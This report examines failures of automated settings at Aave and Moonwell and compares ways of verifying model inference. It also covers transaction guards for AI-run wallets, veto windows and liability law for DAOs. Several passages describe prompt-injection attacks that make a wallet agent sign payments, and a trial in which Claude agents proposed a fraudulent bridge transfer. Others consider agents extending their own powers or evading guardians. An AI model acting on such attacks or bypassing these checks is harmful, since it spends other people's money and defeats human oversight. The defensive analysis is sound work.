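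| Incident | What people delegated | Where the fault lay | Who bore the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aave's website, August 2022 | Screening visitors | A human setting | Blocked users |
| Ether loans at Aave, February 2026 | Adjusting an interest rate | Disputed | Possibly depositors |
| Staked ether at Aave, March 2026 | Updating a limit on a price | A fixed rule | Mostly the DAO, under a plan to refund borrowers |
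| Moonwell, February 2026 | Help with writing and reviewing code | A wrong setting that people approved | Borrowers and the lending service |

### Blocked for receiving money

On August 8, 2022, the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, a service that mixes payments to hide their origin. The next day, someone used it to send small amounts of ether to well-known people and companies. The recipients included Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, and the clothing brand Puma, according to CoinDesk's *Someone Is Trolling Celebs by Sending ETH From Tornado Cash* (2022). Blockworks' *DeFi Web Apps Block Users Hit by Tornado Cash ‘Dust Attack’* reports that more than 600 addresses received the payments, which their owners had no way to refuse.

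Aave's website checked visitors' addresses with TRM Labs, a screening company. TRM can report whether an address is itself under sanctions, has dealt directly with a sanctioned address, or is linked to one through intermediaries. Each client decides which results are grounds for blocking an address. Aave's website blocked people whose only link to a sanctioned address was the unwanted ether, including Justin Sun, the founder of the Tron blockchain.

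The Block's *Aave says on-chain wallet address censorship would require DAO consensus* (2022) reports that Aave blamed the blocking on a misconfiguration in its own connection to TRM's service. TRM's data were accurate, since the blocked addresses had received money from Tornado Cash. The mistake was to treat receiving money as a sign of guilt, when strangers can send payments as freely as they can rate agents in the ERC-8004 registry.

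Sun reported his block on Friday, August 12, and Aave said by Monday that it had corrected the setting. The lending contracts kept working throughout, so blocked users could still reach them through another website. The reports describe users losing access but mention no financial losses, although a borrower who couldn't add collateral while prices were falling might have lost money.

The website's operators could have prevented the address blocking, but the DAO had no part in the decision. In *Address Blocking and TRM Labs*, a member complained that nobody had asked the DAO whether to block addresses or use TRM at all.

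In response, TRM stopped attaching risk to addresses that had dealt with Tornado Cash only before the sanctions. Clients can also set a minimum amount, which forces an attacker to spend more on each victim. But TRM would not dismiss suspected unwanted payments without guidance from regulators, because a wrong guess could expose its clients to penalties.

### An interest rate that fell during a shortage

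By 2026 Aave had delegated some of its financial settings to software from Chaos Labs, a risk-management company. One program adjusted the interest rate on ether loans. Depositors can withdraw only ether that nobody has borrowed, so Aave raises the rate sharply when borrowers have taken most of it. If *u* is the share of deposits on loan and *k* is a set threshold, the rate above the threshold is

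*r* = *s*₁ + *s*₂(*u* − *k*)/(1 − *k*),

where *s*₁ is the rate at the threshold and *s*₂ is the extra charge when all the ether is on loan.

The DAO had fixed *s*₂ at 20 percent. Chaos Labs argued in *Introducing the Aave Slope2 Risk Oracle* that fixed values made rates jump during a shortage, which often led many borrowers to close their positions at once. Its program would start *s*₂ at 8 percent and raise it as a shortage continued. Smart contracts limited changes to 4 percentage points every eight hours.

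The first serious shortage came in February 2026. Another adviser to Aave, LlamaRisk, in *Retro*, reconstructed what happened from public records. On February 6, the share on loan rose above the threshold of 92 percent. Six hours later it stood at 95.42 percent, and *s*₂ fell from 8 to 6.5 percent. On February 15, after very large withdrawals, 99.85 percent was on loan. By then *k* was 94 percent, *s*₁ was 2.45 percent and *s*₂ was 6.73 percent, so the rate was

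2.45 + 6.73 × (99.85 − 94)/(100 − 94) ≈ 9.0 percent.

The old value of *s*₂ would have produced about 22 percent immediately, without any adjustment. The program took 43 hours to raise *s*₂ after the share on loan crossed the threshold again.

Chaos Labs replied to LlamaRisk that 8 percent was a starting value, not a minimum, and that the cut was deliberate. Many people had borrowed ether against staked ether, and a sudden rate increase could have made them all sell together. The shortage passed without leaving Aave any unpaid ether loans. This defence is plausible, but nobody can observe what a 20 percent setting would have done. If the low rate prolonged the shortage, it harmed depositors, who earned less interest and could withdraw almost nothing.

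It is also unclear how much of the decision was made by people and how much by software. Chaos Labs described the cut as a deliberate choice but attributed the slow increases to its algorithm. Outsiders could not check because they could not see the program's internal settings. Chaos Labs denied that the program had departed from its specification but agreed to report more about the program's inputs and actions.

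### The March 2026 liquidations

A second Chaos Labs program caused a clearer failure on March 10, 2026. It updated a limit on the price of wstETH, a token backed by staked ether that slowly gains value against ether as rewards build up. An attacker who inflated its price could borrow too much against it, so Aave caps the exchange rate at

reference rate × (1 + maximum yearly growth × years since the reference date).

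Chaos Labs explained in *Post-Mortem* that the program tried to raise the reference rate from 1.1572 ether to 1.2282 and set the reference date to seven days before the update. The smart contract allowed the rate to rise by at most 3 percent every three days, so it stopped at 1.1919. The date had no such limit and changed as requested. The contract then added only seven days of growth to a rate that was too low, which produced a cap of about 1.1939 when the market rate was about 1.2288. The old reference rate was even lower, but it was more than a year old, so the formula had added much more growth to it.

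Aave undervalued wstETH by about 2.85 percent. Each borrower has a health factor, which is the value of the collateral, reduced by a safety margin, divided by the debt. When it falls below 1, anyone may repay part of the loan and take collateral at a discount, which is called liquidation. A borrower whose health factor had been 1.02 fell to 0.99 and could be liquidated, although the market had not changed.

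The Block's *Aave suffers oracle glitch, triggering $26 million in unfair wstETH liquidations* (2026) reported that 34 accounts lost $26 million. That figure is the value of the collateral the liquidators took, without subtracting the loans they repaid for the borrowers. TokenLogic (2026), in *[Direct To AIP] wstETH CAPO Oracle Incident User Reimbursement*, put the users' loss at about 512 ETH, or roughly $1 million, and proposed that Aave's DAO refund them in full. Money recovered from firms that had profited reduced the DAO's expected cost to about 317 ETH.

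According to Rekt's *Aave*, the update took effect one block after the program submitted it, and nobody reviewed it first. LlamaRisk reports in *Post-Mortem* that it noticed the liquidations within minutes but had no power to approve or stop updates. People with authority over Aave's risk settings then corrected the price by hand. Chaos Labs had announced the correction by the time The Block published its story, about 14 hours after the update.

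Chaos Labs first called this a configuration problem and denied that the program's design was at fault. LlamaRisk replied that the 3 percent limit was public and permanent, so the program should have allowed for it. Running the update on a copy of the blockchain would have exposed the error. LlamaRisk had an interest in the outcome because it was asking for the power to co-sign updates, but its explanation fits the facts better. Later in *Post-Mortem*, Chaos Labs conceded that setting the rate and date together under such a limit was prone to error. It planned a check to reject any cap below the current rate plus a margin for growth.

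Chaos Labs also pointed to thousands of earlier updates without incident, but other programs had made them. This update was the new program's first. The failure came from arithmetic that would give the same wrong result every time, though the program's name, "Risk Agent", may suggest AI.

Although Chaos Labs accepted responsibility, the refund plan drew on Aave's treasury. One member supported paying users immediately but wanted the companies responsible to repay the DAO, arguing that they would otherwise have no financial reason to test their work properly.

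Chaos Labs later left Aave. In *Chaos Labs Is Leaving Aave*, the company cited financial losses on the contract and disagreements about how to manage risk. Its *Orderly Transition and Offboarding Plan for Chaos Labs* provided for switching off the programs that set interest rates and borrowing limits and leaving those settings to two human signers. In August 2026, a written proposal, TokenLogic's *[Risk Stewards] August 2026*, recommended changing the ether interest rate. Aave returned to human control because a supplier left, and it had not established that people set the rates better.

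### Moonwell's missing multiplication

Moonwell's $1.78 million loss began with a routine upgrade on February 15, 2026. One cbETH was worth about 1.12 ether, so its dollar price was 1.12 times that of ether. The new setting left out this multiplication, so the contracts priced cbETH at about $1.12.

Suppose a borrower had deposited ten cbETH, worth $22,000, and owed $10,000. Moonwell now valued the collateral at $11.20. A liquidator could repay about $11 and take all ten tokens. The borrower would lose $22,000 of collateral but keep the borrowed $10,000, for a net loss of $12,000. Moonwell would be left with about $9,989 of debt that the borrower had no reason to repay.

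The code change named Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, as co-author. Rekt's *Moonwell* recounts that Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant, reviewed the change and that human reviewers then approved it. Copilot, the human reviewers and the DAO's voters, 99.1 percent of whom supported the upgrade, all missed the error.

OECD's *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, blames faulty code that Claude co-authored. Rekt, whose author is anonymous, also concludes that the AI made the error. But Rekt lists only other repairs by Claude, such as a check for negative prices, and not the faulty price setting. Xia and colleagues note that Moonwell's own post-mortem did not attribute the incident to AI-generated code. The evidence supports only the conclusion that AI help with writing and reviewing the code did not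 prevent the mistake.

A simple test could have prevented it. Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude* quotes Mikko Ohtamaa of the company Trading Strategy as saying that automated tests catch such errors whether a person or an AI wrote the code. Moonwell had tests, but none checked whether the price was sensible.

Liquidation programs acted in the same block as the upgrade. Moonwell's risk manager cut the borrowing limit to almost nothing within four minutes, which stopped new loans but not liquidations. Correcting the price required a vote and a waiting period that together took five days, and nobody could bypass them.

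About 181 borrowers lost $2.68 million, according to a summary on the exchange MEXC's website. The recovery plan offered them about $310,000 immediately and the rest over 12 months from Moonwell's future income. The DAO still had to vote on the plan, The Cryptonomist (2026) reports.

### AI agents that hold money

None of these four incidents involved an attacker persuading an AI agent to send its money. Such a transfer would result from a fault in the model's judgment, and a blockchain's ordinary checks would not catch it.

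*Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) distinguishes agents by how much they can do. An agent that only reads data or prepares transactions can mislead its user, but one that signs transactions can spend the user's money itself.

Suppose a company gives an agent a wallet to pay suppliers, and an attacker uses prompt injection in an invoice to make the agent sign a payment. The signature is valid and the balance is sufficient, so every validator follows the rules by accepting the payment, and the company loses its money.

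Correcting a faulty formula prevents the same error from happening again, but an attacker can keep rewording a request. If each attempt independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts would work is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent.

A spending limit outside the model's control would reduce the loss even if the attacker tricked the model. Algithami's survey explains why such attacks are possible and dangerous but does not measure how often they succeed.

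### When people were the slower or weaker safeguard

Moonwell's five-day process gave members time to examine a proposal before it took effect, but also kept a wrong price in place while borrowers lost their collateral. Aave recovered faster because it had already authorized people to change certain settings without a new vote. This emergency power requires trust in the people who hold it, which is one reason to require two signatures.

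Even a quick human response would have come too late for many victims. In an earlier Moonwell incident, in November 2025, an oracle priced one token at about 1.65 million ether. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell accrues almost $3.7 million of bad debt after oracle malfunction* reports that an attacker exploited the error within 30 seconds. Only a check that ran before the contracts accepted the price could have prevented the loss.

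People also make pricing errors without AI. The lending service Inverse Finance undervalued a token by a factor of ten billion because someone did not account for its unusual number of decimal places. In *Fix WBTC FiRM Price Feed and Return Whitehatted Funds*, contributors called for stronger automated checks and, in the long term, less direct human control over critical settings.

A check that rejected any sudden price change above 10 percent would have stopped the errors at Inverse Finance and Moonwell. It would have missed Aave's 2.85 percent error, which only a test designed for that token could have caught. It might also reject a correct price during a crash, when a lending service most needs one.

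Automation also saves a lot of work. *February 2026* (2026), a monthly report on Aave's risk management, counts 179 automated updates for one group of tokens and 34 updates to deposit and borrowing limits. Without automation, two human signers would have had to approve nearly eight changes a day on average, and they might have delayed urgent ones or approved them with little thought.

### Rates and unnoticed failures

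These cases cannot show whether automated settings fail more often than human ones. That would require counting both kinds of decision and measuring the harm each caused. The number of automated updates is a poor basis for comparison because some errors do more harm than others. A borrowing limit that is too low only prevents new loans, while a price that is too low can cause existing borrowers to lose their collateral.

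Published incidents are also an uneven sample. Liquidations leave public records and victims who know what they lost. LlamaRisk found the unexpected cut in Aave's interest rate by comparing the program's behaviour with its published description. A similar cut in a smaller market might have gone unexamined.

Sun could draw attention to being blocked because he was famous. TRM Labs wrote that many other users with unintentional links to Tornado Cash had lost access to platforms, but it did not say how many or for how long.

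## Tests of safeguards: verifying models and limiting their powers

Chaos Labs kept its program's settings private, so outsiders could not tell why Aave's interest rate fell during a shortage. With an AI model, people may be unable to explain a particular answer even if the operator publishes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The operator can also replace the model without telling anyone.

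Secrecy is the easiest of these problems to reduce, because cryptography can confirm some facts about hidden data. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) applies this to the training of models with up to 13 billion parameters (the individual weights). For the largest model, generating a proof took 130.6 seconds for a sample of 512 tokens (words or parts of words). Such a proof can show that the training calculations were correct, but not that the training data were accurate.

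Cryptography cannot make a complex model understandable. Users can only test it on questions with known answers and limit the harm a wrong answer can do.

Changes that users cannot see need a third remedy. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways an operator can save money, such as running a smaller model, ignoring part of a long request or reusing an old answer. Users can rarely detect occasional substitutions from the text alone. But if the operator publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the model's weights, a DAO can approve it and require evidence that each later answer came from the same model. There are three main ways to provide this evidence.

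### Cryptographic proofs

A proof of inference shows that a model with a given fingerprint produced a given answer. The operator runs the model, records the intermediate results and converts each step into equations that hold only if the step is correct. Software then combines the equations into polynomials and compares them at random points. Two different polynomials of degree *d* can agree at no more than *d* points, so if there are *N* possible points, a false claim passes one comparison with probability at most

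*d*/*N*.

In *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), *N* is about 2¹²⁴ for most checks, so cheating by luck is practically impossible. Users have to trust the cryptography and the software that checks the proof, but not the operator. If the proof is also "zero-knowledge", it reveals nothing about the model's weights.

This year, Xia and colleagues described verifying large language models as infeasible. They put the practical limit for cryptographic proofs at about 1 billion parameters, but also cited a system that had proved a 13-billion-parameter model's computation in under 15 minutes.

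Results from November 2026 have made this view outdated. Solberg's system proved a 4,096-token run of a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor, for 6.4 cents. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which handles a model with 400.7 billion parameters, of which each token uses about 16 billion. According to Solberg, FlashProve took 223 seconds to prove a batch of 24 prompts of 1,024 tokens each.

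Proofs still take much more computation than running a model. Song puts FlashProve's overhead at 71 to 93 times, and Solberg's is about 90 times compared with fast commercial-style software. A validator without a graphics processor would struggle, because *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports 57 tokens a minute on an ordinary processor for a model with only 0.27 billion parameters.

FlashProve's proofs are zero-knowledge, but by default each one checks only a single token, the model's most likely next one. That could be enough for a flood claim if the model answers only "yes" or "no", but not if it reasons at length first. Solberg's system checks the whole answer, but its proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 19,000 of them would reveal the weights, so it suits models whose weights are already public. Each 4,096-token proof is about 135 MiB, far too large to store routinely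 on a blockchain.

A proof must also cover any random choices the model makes. If a model approves a bad grant 10 percent of the time, an operator who can rerun it 22 times has a 90 percent chance of getting at least one approval, and can then publish that result. Solberg's system prevents this by deriving the random choices from a value that the client supplies.

Checking only a sample of the work is cheaper. Song's design does this while the operator's normal software runs unchanged. If a fraction σ of the work is wrong and the proof checks *k* random pieces, the chance of catching an error is

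1 − (1 − σ)ᵏ.

The default threshold is σ = 0.5, so an operator who skips slightly less than half of the work may not be caught. Lowering it to 0.1 raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and the computation needed for the proof about 6.6 times. Song's design is also less tested at scale. Its main timed proof took 450 seconds for a 0.6-billion-parameter model.

### Re-running a disputed answer

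Optimistic verification requires no proof unless somebody objects. The operator deposits a stake and commits to the model, the input and the answer. The answer becomes final if nobody challenges it in time.

A challenger also deposits a stake and runs the model again. If the results differ, a smart contract compares the two sides' records at the halfway point. If the records match there, the dispute lies in the second half, and otherwise it lies in the first. The contract keeps halving the disputed part until one operation remains, which it can check itself. For a calculation with a trillion steps, this takes 40 rounds. The loser forfeits its stake.

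Computers that run the same model correctly can get slightly different results because their chips round decimals differently. *TAO* (2025) therefore allows a small tolerance for each operation. In some cases a committee decides whether a difference is within the tolerance, so users must trust the committee as well.

This method takes little more computation than running the model normally. Xia and colleagues cite a demonstration with a 7-billion-parameter model on ordinary PCs. The main drawback is delay. *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (2025) gives a typical challenge period of seven days, far too long for a lending contract that needs a price.

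At least one honest challenger must also be checking answers, and this may not be profitable. Suppose that re-running an answer costs 1 cent and catching a false one earns $50. Checking every answer is profitable only if more than one in 5,000 is false, so a system that deters cheating well also drives challengers away. *Fortytwo* (2025) reports that one such service processed millions of answers without a successful attack, which is encouraging, although an attack would have gone unnoticed if nobody checked the false answer. Challengers also need the model's weights, which rules out many commercial models.

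### Secure hardware

Some chips have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that even the computer's owner is not supposed to read or alter. When the model's software starts, the chip calculates a fingerprint of that software and signs it with a key from the manufacturer. A user checks the signature and fingerprint before sending any data. The fingerprint has to cover the weights as well as the program, or the operator could still swap the model.

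The same technique can protect users' data. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes a system in which only servers that have passed such a check can read customers' requests.

Secure hardware is the method industry uses most, according to Xia and colleagues, because it is fast and works with almost any model. In one test they cite, better use of memory cut an image classifier's running time from 26 times normal to 1.09 times normal. That result is weak evidence of how much secure hardware would slow today's language models.

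Users have to trust the manufacturer's keys and the chip's resistance to attack. Researchers have extracted secrets from Intel's SGX system through side channels, which are indirect clues such as timing. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* says that the guarantee for Nvidia's H100 processor excludes sophisticated physical attacks. But the check is meant to keep the operator honest, and the operator often has physical access to the machine.

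| | Cryptographic proof | Re-running after a challenge | Secure hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom users must trust | The designers of the cryptography and checking software | At least one active challenger, and sometimes a committee | The chip's manufacturer |
| Largest language model | 400.7 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters in the cited demonstration | Limited mainly by the hardware's memory |
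| Computing cost | About 70 to 95 times normal | Close to normal without a dispute | Close to normal in the image test |
| Delay | Minutes for a long request | Typically seven days | Little |

### What a correct proof leaves open

If the web page in the flood example names the wrong village, all five validators can prove that they ran the approved model and still give the wrong answer. Song explicitly excludes the truth of information from outside tools. A proof would also be valid if hidden text in an invoice had tricked the model into signing a payment.

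Proofs also do nothing about the mistakes that validators share when they run the same model.

A model changed to allow exact proofs can behave differently from the original. Solberg replaced the original model's decimals with whole numbers to make such proofs possible, and the two versions chose the same next token at 86.3 percent of positions in a test text. Most of the differences may be harmless, but a DAO that tested the original should also test the whole-number version before relying on it.

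### A check on what a transaction does

Other safeguards are designed for cases where the model is wrong. *Proof-Gated Signing* (Ghosh, 2026) gives the wallet's signing key to a separate program, the guard, so an AI agent can propose transactions but cannot sign them.

The guard first runs each proposal on a copy of the blockchain and measures its effects on the wallet. Direct payments may go only to approved recipients, up to a limit for each. The wallet must not give an unknown contract lasting permission to spend its tokens or hand over ownership of its contracts. Other transactions must keep the unexplained loss *L* within

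*L* ≤ 0.03*V* + $25,

where *V* is the value leaving the wallet, apart from approved payments. An agent that sells $10,000 of ether may therefore lose up to $325 to fees and price changes. The guard tests the rule for every price within 0.5 percent of the current one. It also limits total losses to $5,000 per session.

A proposal can pass these checks and still cause harm if someone changes the conditions before the transaction takes effect. For example, a token's owner could raise its transfer fee from zero to 90 percent. The guard therefore attaches minimum results to the transaction, such as the amount the recipient must receive. If the result falls short, the wallet cancels the whole transaction.

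Ghosh tested the guard on 140 harmful and 120 harmless scenarios.

| Safeguard | Harmful scenarios prevented | Harmless scenarios allowed | Total gain to attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | $12.18 million |
| Allowlist of approved contracts, actions and recipients | 71.4% | 83.3% | $558,000 |
| The guard's checks before signing only | 57.9% | 97.5% | $855,000 |
| The full guard | 93.6% | 97.5% | $42,000 |

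Most of the improvement came from the minimum results. In the 50 scenarios where conditions changed after the check, the attacker gained nothing against the full guard. The version that checked only before signing missed all 50 attacks. The allowlist missed 40 because it approved contracts by name and could not detect changes in their behaviour.

On a smaller set of 120 scenarios, Ghosh also tested an AI judge, Claude Opus 5.5, which compared each transaction with the user's request. The judge prevented 58.3 percent of the attacks, while the full guard prevented 93.3 percent. Showing the judge a simulation of each transaction did not improve its overall rate. With the simulation, it caught more fake exchanges but approved all five attacks in which an exchange's owner later replaced the code, compared with two without it. The simulations of those five attacks were accurate when they ran because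 the code had not yet been replaced.

The judge's one advantage was that it flagged risky trades with no minimum price before anyone had exploited them. A DAO could therefore use the AI judge to flag suspicious intentions and the guard to limit the result.

These percentages do not predict performance against real attackers, because Ghosh designed both the guard and the scenarios. An independent audit of the first version found a flaw that let a token's owner skim money from payments, and Ghosh then fixed it.

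All nine failures came from attacks that caused many small losses, each within the rules. The session limit kept the attacker's gain below $5,000 each time, but losses over ten sessions could reach nearly $50,000. Whoever can start new sessions therefore controls how much can be lost in total. The limit also blocked some legitimate work, because ordinary trading costs count towards it.

The guard also depends on accurate prices. If it had used Moonwell's faulty price of $1.12 for cbETH, an agent could have traded away ten tokens worth $22,000 in total for nothing, because the guard would have counted a loss of $11.20, well within the $25 allowance.

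### A small trial with AI agents

The scenarios used scripts, so Ghosh also let two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and a smaller Claude Haiku model, operate the wallet. Each attempted ten tasks, six of which contained an attack. Both models ignored a false invoice and a fake exchange, but proposed sending ether to a fake "bridge", a service that is supposed to move money to another blockchain. The guard and the allowlist each blocked the transfer.

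The guard refused the fake bridge without detecting the fraud. It would refuse a real bridge as well, because money leaves the wallet and nothing comes back immediately. To let real bridges through, someone would have to approve them in advance, and the protection would then depend on the quality of that list.

According to its own output, the smaller model also tried to follow two other attacks, but a separate safety filter blocked it before any proposal reached the guard. The trial shows that some attacks work on capable models, but it gives no useful estimate of how often, because it had only 20 runs and the agents knew they were in a test.

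### When a 48-hour veto is real

A guard cannot check whether a grant is worthwhile, so a DAO may want people to review large payments. If an AI agent schedules a $200,000 grant at 6 p.m. on Friday and a smart contract will pay it 48 hours later, people have until 6 p.m. on Sunday to review it before it is paid.

If reviewers see the notice of the agent's proposed payment at 9 a.m. on Saturday, they have 33 hours left to veto it. If they then take 12 hours to find and check the recipient's identity, the budget and the agent's reasons, they have 21 hours to decide. A veto that requires a three-day vote of all members would come too late, however many of them objected.

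The DAO could instead appoint five guardians and require three to cancel a payment. If each has a 60 percent chance of responding in time, independently of the others, the chance that at least three respond is

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 68 percent.

If any one guardian could cancel a payment, the figure would be 99 percent, but a single guardian could then block every grant. A reasonable compromise is to let one guardian pause a payment for a few days and require three to cancel it. Real response rates may be lower than calculated because guardians tend to be away at the same times, such as holidays.

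The cancellation must also reach the blockchain before the payment does. The agent must not be able to replace the guardians, shorten the delay or keep rescheduling the grant until nobody responds.

Delays can also cause harm, as they did to Moonwell's borrowers when a wrong price stayed in place for five days. A DAO could let emergency staff stop new loans immediately and reserve the delay for changes that increase risk. It would have to define those changes carefully, because lowering the price of collateral caused the liquidations at Aave even though it looks cautious.

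### Reviewers who trust the machine

A person with enough time and authority may still approve whatever the software recommends. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) tested this with a simulated flight task. When a computer aid failed to announce an event, participants who had the aid responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for participants without one. Some participants with the aid also followed its wrong advice when reliable instruments contradicted it.

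The participants were students in a laboratory, so the exact figures may not apply to DAO members with their own money at stake. But the danger is similar if an agent is usually right and its reviewers see dozens of sound proposals for every bad one. A record with no vetoes could mean that the agent works well or that reviewers aren't reading its proposals.

A DAO can test whether its reviewers catch faulty proposals by occasionally adding one with a known fault and a safeguard that prevents it from paying out. If reviewers caught all of 20 such proposals, the DAO could be 95 percent confident that they missed fewer than about 14 percent of similar faults. Reviewers could also record their own view before seeing the AI agent's recommendation, so that the DAO could measure how often the advice changes their minds.

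### Authority that expires and appeals that can succeed

An expiry date on an agent's powers protects members who stop paying attention, but only if software enforces it. Software did not enforce one for Event Horizon's borrowed votes. A wallet could reject an agent's transactions after a set date unless members renewed the agent's authority. People should have to vote for renewal, because an agent that could vote to extend its own powers could keep them past the date.

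Vetoes and expiry dates protect the DAO, but not an applicant the agent wrongly rejects or a user it blocks. These people need a way to appeal. GenLayer sends appeals to more AI validators, but it would be better if a person who can look at new evidence could also hear them.

Any bond should be small compared with the claim. The contract should hold the disputed money until the appeal period ends, or the DAO should keep a reserve to pay people who win appeals.

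## Who answers for an automated decision: court cases and statutes

A DAO may have no reserve to repay users who lose money because of its decisions, or its members may vote against a refund. The users can sue, but they first have to identify a defendant.

Suppose a lending DAO has no registered company or association behind it. Two programmers write an upgrade that sets a token's price too low. An AI delegate votes for it with 300,000 votes, 200 from each of 1,500 members. The upgrade passes 520,000 to 400,000, and liquidations then cost borrowers $2 million. Without the delegate's votes, the upgrade would have failed 220,000 to 400,000.

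No court appears to have decided who answers for a decision an AI makes in managing a blockchain network. Existing rulings cover parts of the question, such as whether people can sue a DAO and whether its members are partners.

| Party | What it controlled | What it knew | Possible legal ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors of the upgrade | The code and its tests | Which setting they had changed | Negligence |
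| Operator of the AI delegate | The choice of model, its instructions and the voting key | How the agent had performed in tests, if there were any | Negligence, breach of contract, partnership |
| Developer of the model | Training and general safeguards | That the model makes mistakes, but nothing about this vote | Defective product, negligence |
| Members who lent votes | Whether to lend them and when to take them back | Perhaps only that an AI would vote | Partnership |
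| Other token holders | Their own votes | What the proposal said, if they read it | Partnership |

### The authors of the upgrade

To prove negligence, the borrowers would have to show that the authors owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused the loss. Failing to test the new price would be good evidence of carelessness. The authors might reply that they only proposed the code and the DAO adopted it, but this defence is weak if voters relied on them to test the code.

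The closest precedent is *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*, a California case about a hacker who tricked a developer and stole users' money. According to Proskauer's *DAO Deemed General Partnership in Negligence Suit over Crypto Hack*, the users argued that the service and its partners had a duty to secure deposits and supervise developers. The defendants replied that the users had kept custody of their own money. Courthouse News reports that Judge Burns rejected this argument because the attack on one developer had given the hacker access to all of that money. His March 2023 ruling let part of the case proceed but did not find anyone negligent.

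In *Risley v. Universal Navigation* (2023), a New York federal judge dismissed a suit against the developers of the exchange Uniswap. Strangers had used the exchange to sell scam tokens, but its own contracts had worked as designed. That reasoning would not help the developers in the invented case, because their code was wrong. They might have a better defense in the "economic loss" rule, which in many US states limits negligence claims for purely financial harm.

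### The operator of the AI delegate

The operator of an automated system could not easily blame the software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages because its website's chatbot had wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

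Moffatt was the airline's customer, whereas the borrowers had no dealings with the delegate's operator. The members who lent votes could sue for breach of contract if the operator had promised careful review, but their loss might be small. The borrowers would have to persuade a court that someone who votes in a DAO owes a duty of care to its users. Shareholders in an ordinary company generally don't owe its customers anything for voting unwisely.

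A court would also have to decide what the operator knew. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced a related question in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), after a fault at a cryptocurrency exchange led programs to trade at about 250 times the market price. The exchange reversed the trades, and the trader who had profited sued. The court held that the relevant knowledge is the programmer's when a program always responds to the same input in the same way. The trader's programmer had not known that anyone would trade by mistake, so the exchange lost.

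This approach fits a language model poorly, because its operator may have no expectation about a particular vote. The borrowers could instead challenge the decision to deploy the model. If the operator's own tests showed that the model missed one pricing error in four, letting it vote on price settings was arguably careless. A cryptographic proof of which model voted would not rebut that argument.

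### The model's developer and EU product law

The developer is probably the richest defendant but had the least to do with the vote. It did not choose the DAO, write the agent's instructions or see the proposal. A negligence claim would be stronger if the developer had advertised the model as suitable for approving financial software without supervision.

In the European Union, the borrowers might not need to prove carelessness. The revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products and explicitly includes software. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026, and the 1985 directive still covers earlier ones. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. It can also presume a defect if one is likely but technical complexity makes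 it excessively difficult to prove.

The delegate's operator could also count as a manufacturer if it sold the agent under its own name or substantially modified the product. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt, which might protect volunteers who wrote the upgrade.

The main obstacle is that the directive may not cover the borrowers' kind of loss. It covers death, injury, damage to property and destruction or corruption of data, but its recitals exclude pure economic loss. Only individuals can claim, and they cannot claim for property used exclusively for professional purposes. The liquidators received the borrowers' tokens intact, so a court might well find that nothing was damaged or destroyed. A borrower could argue that losing a token is equivalent to losing a physical object, but there is little support for that argument in the text.

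The proposed AI Liability Directive would have helped the borrowers more. The European Commission introduced it in September 2022 to make claims under national fault rules easier, including claims for financial loss where national law allows them. Claimants would still have had to prove the defendant's fault, but in some cases courts would have presumed that this fault caused the AI system's output, unless the defendant rebutted the presumption. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and it formally did so that October. The borrowers would therefore have to rely on national law, which differs from country to country.

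### When a DAO counts as a defendant

The borrowers could also sue the DAO itself. In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Ooki DAO* (2023), in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the federal regulator accused the DAO of running an unregistered trading platform. The founders had transferred the platform from a company to the DAO in 2021, apparently to avoid regulation. Nobody appeared in court for the DAO, so the judge assumed the regulator's factual claims were true.

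The judge ruled that the DAO was an unincorporated association and therefore a "person" under the law on commodity trading. Token holders controlled the platform because they could vote to change its code, suspend trading or direct where deposits went. The court imposed a penalty of $643,542, or $214,514 for each of three violations, and ordered the website's removal. This was a final default judgment, so the arguments were not tested in a contested trial.

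Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* notes that the judgment held no member personally liable. It is also unclear who the members were. Ifrah Law's *CFTC Wins Suit Against DAO with Potential Broad Implications for DAO Ecosystem* quotes the regulator's view that people join the DAO when they vote their tokens to affect a result. But Kramer Levin's *Ooki DAO Default Judgment* points out that the court discussed membership when deciding whether the regulator had properly notified the DAO of the lawsuit, so the court may not have meant to define who would have to pay.

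### When members count as partners

The risk to members is greater if the DAO is a general partnership. Under California law, people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners can form one without intending to. Each partner is normally liable for all of its debts. A partner with 1 percent of the tokens could have to pay the borrowers the full $2 million and then try to recover the other partners' shares from them. A vote against the upgrade would not by itself remove this liability.

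In *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024), US District Judge Vince Chhabria considered such a claim against Lido, a service that stakes its users' ether. Andrew Samuels had bought about 132 of Lido's voting tokens on an exchange and sold them at a loss. He sued under securities law, not over a faulty vote, arguing that Lido should have registered the tokens as securities and that four investment firms were its partners.

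A company created to argue Lido's side claimed that Lido was autonomous software that nobody could sue. Chhabria rejected that claim because Samuels had described an organization with a treasury, votes by token holders and more than 70 employees. The claim would be harder to reject if AI agents cast nearly all the votes and did most of the work, as in the last stage of QOC DAO. People would still have founded the organization and might still receive its profits, but there would be less evidence that they managed it together.

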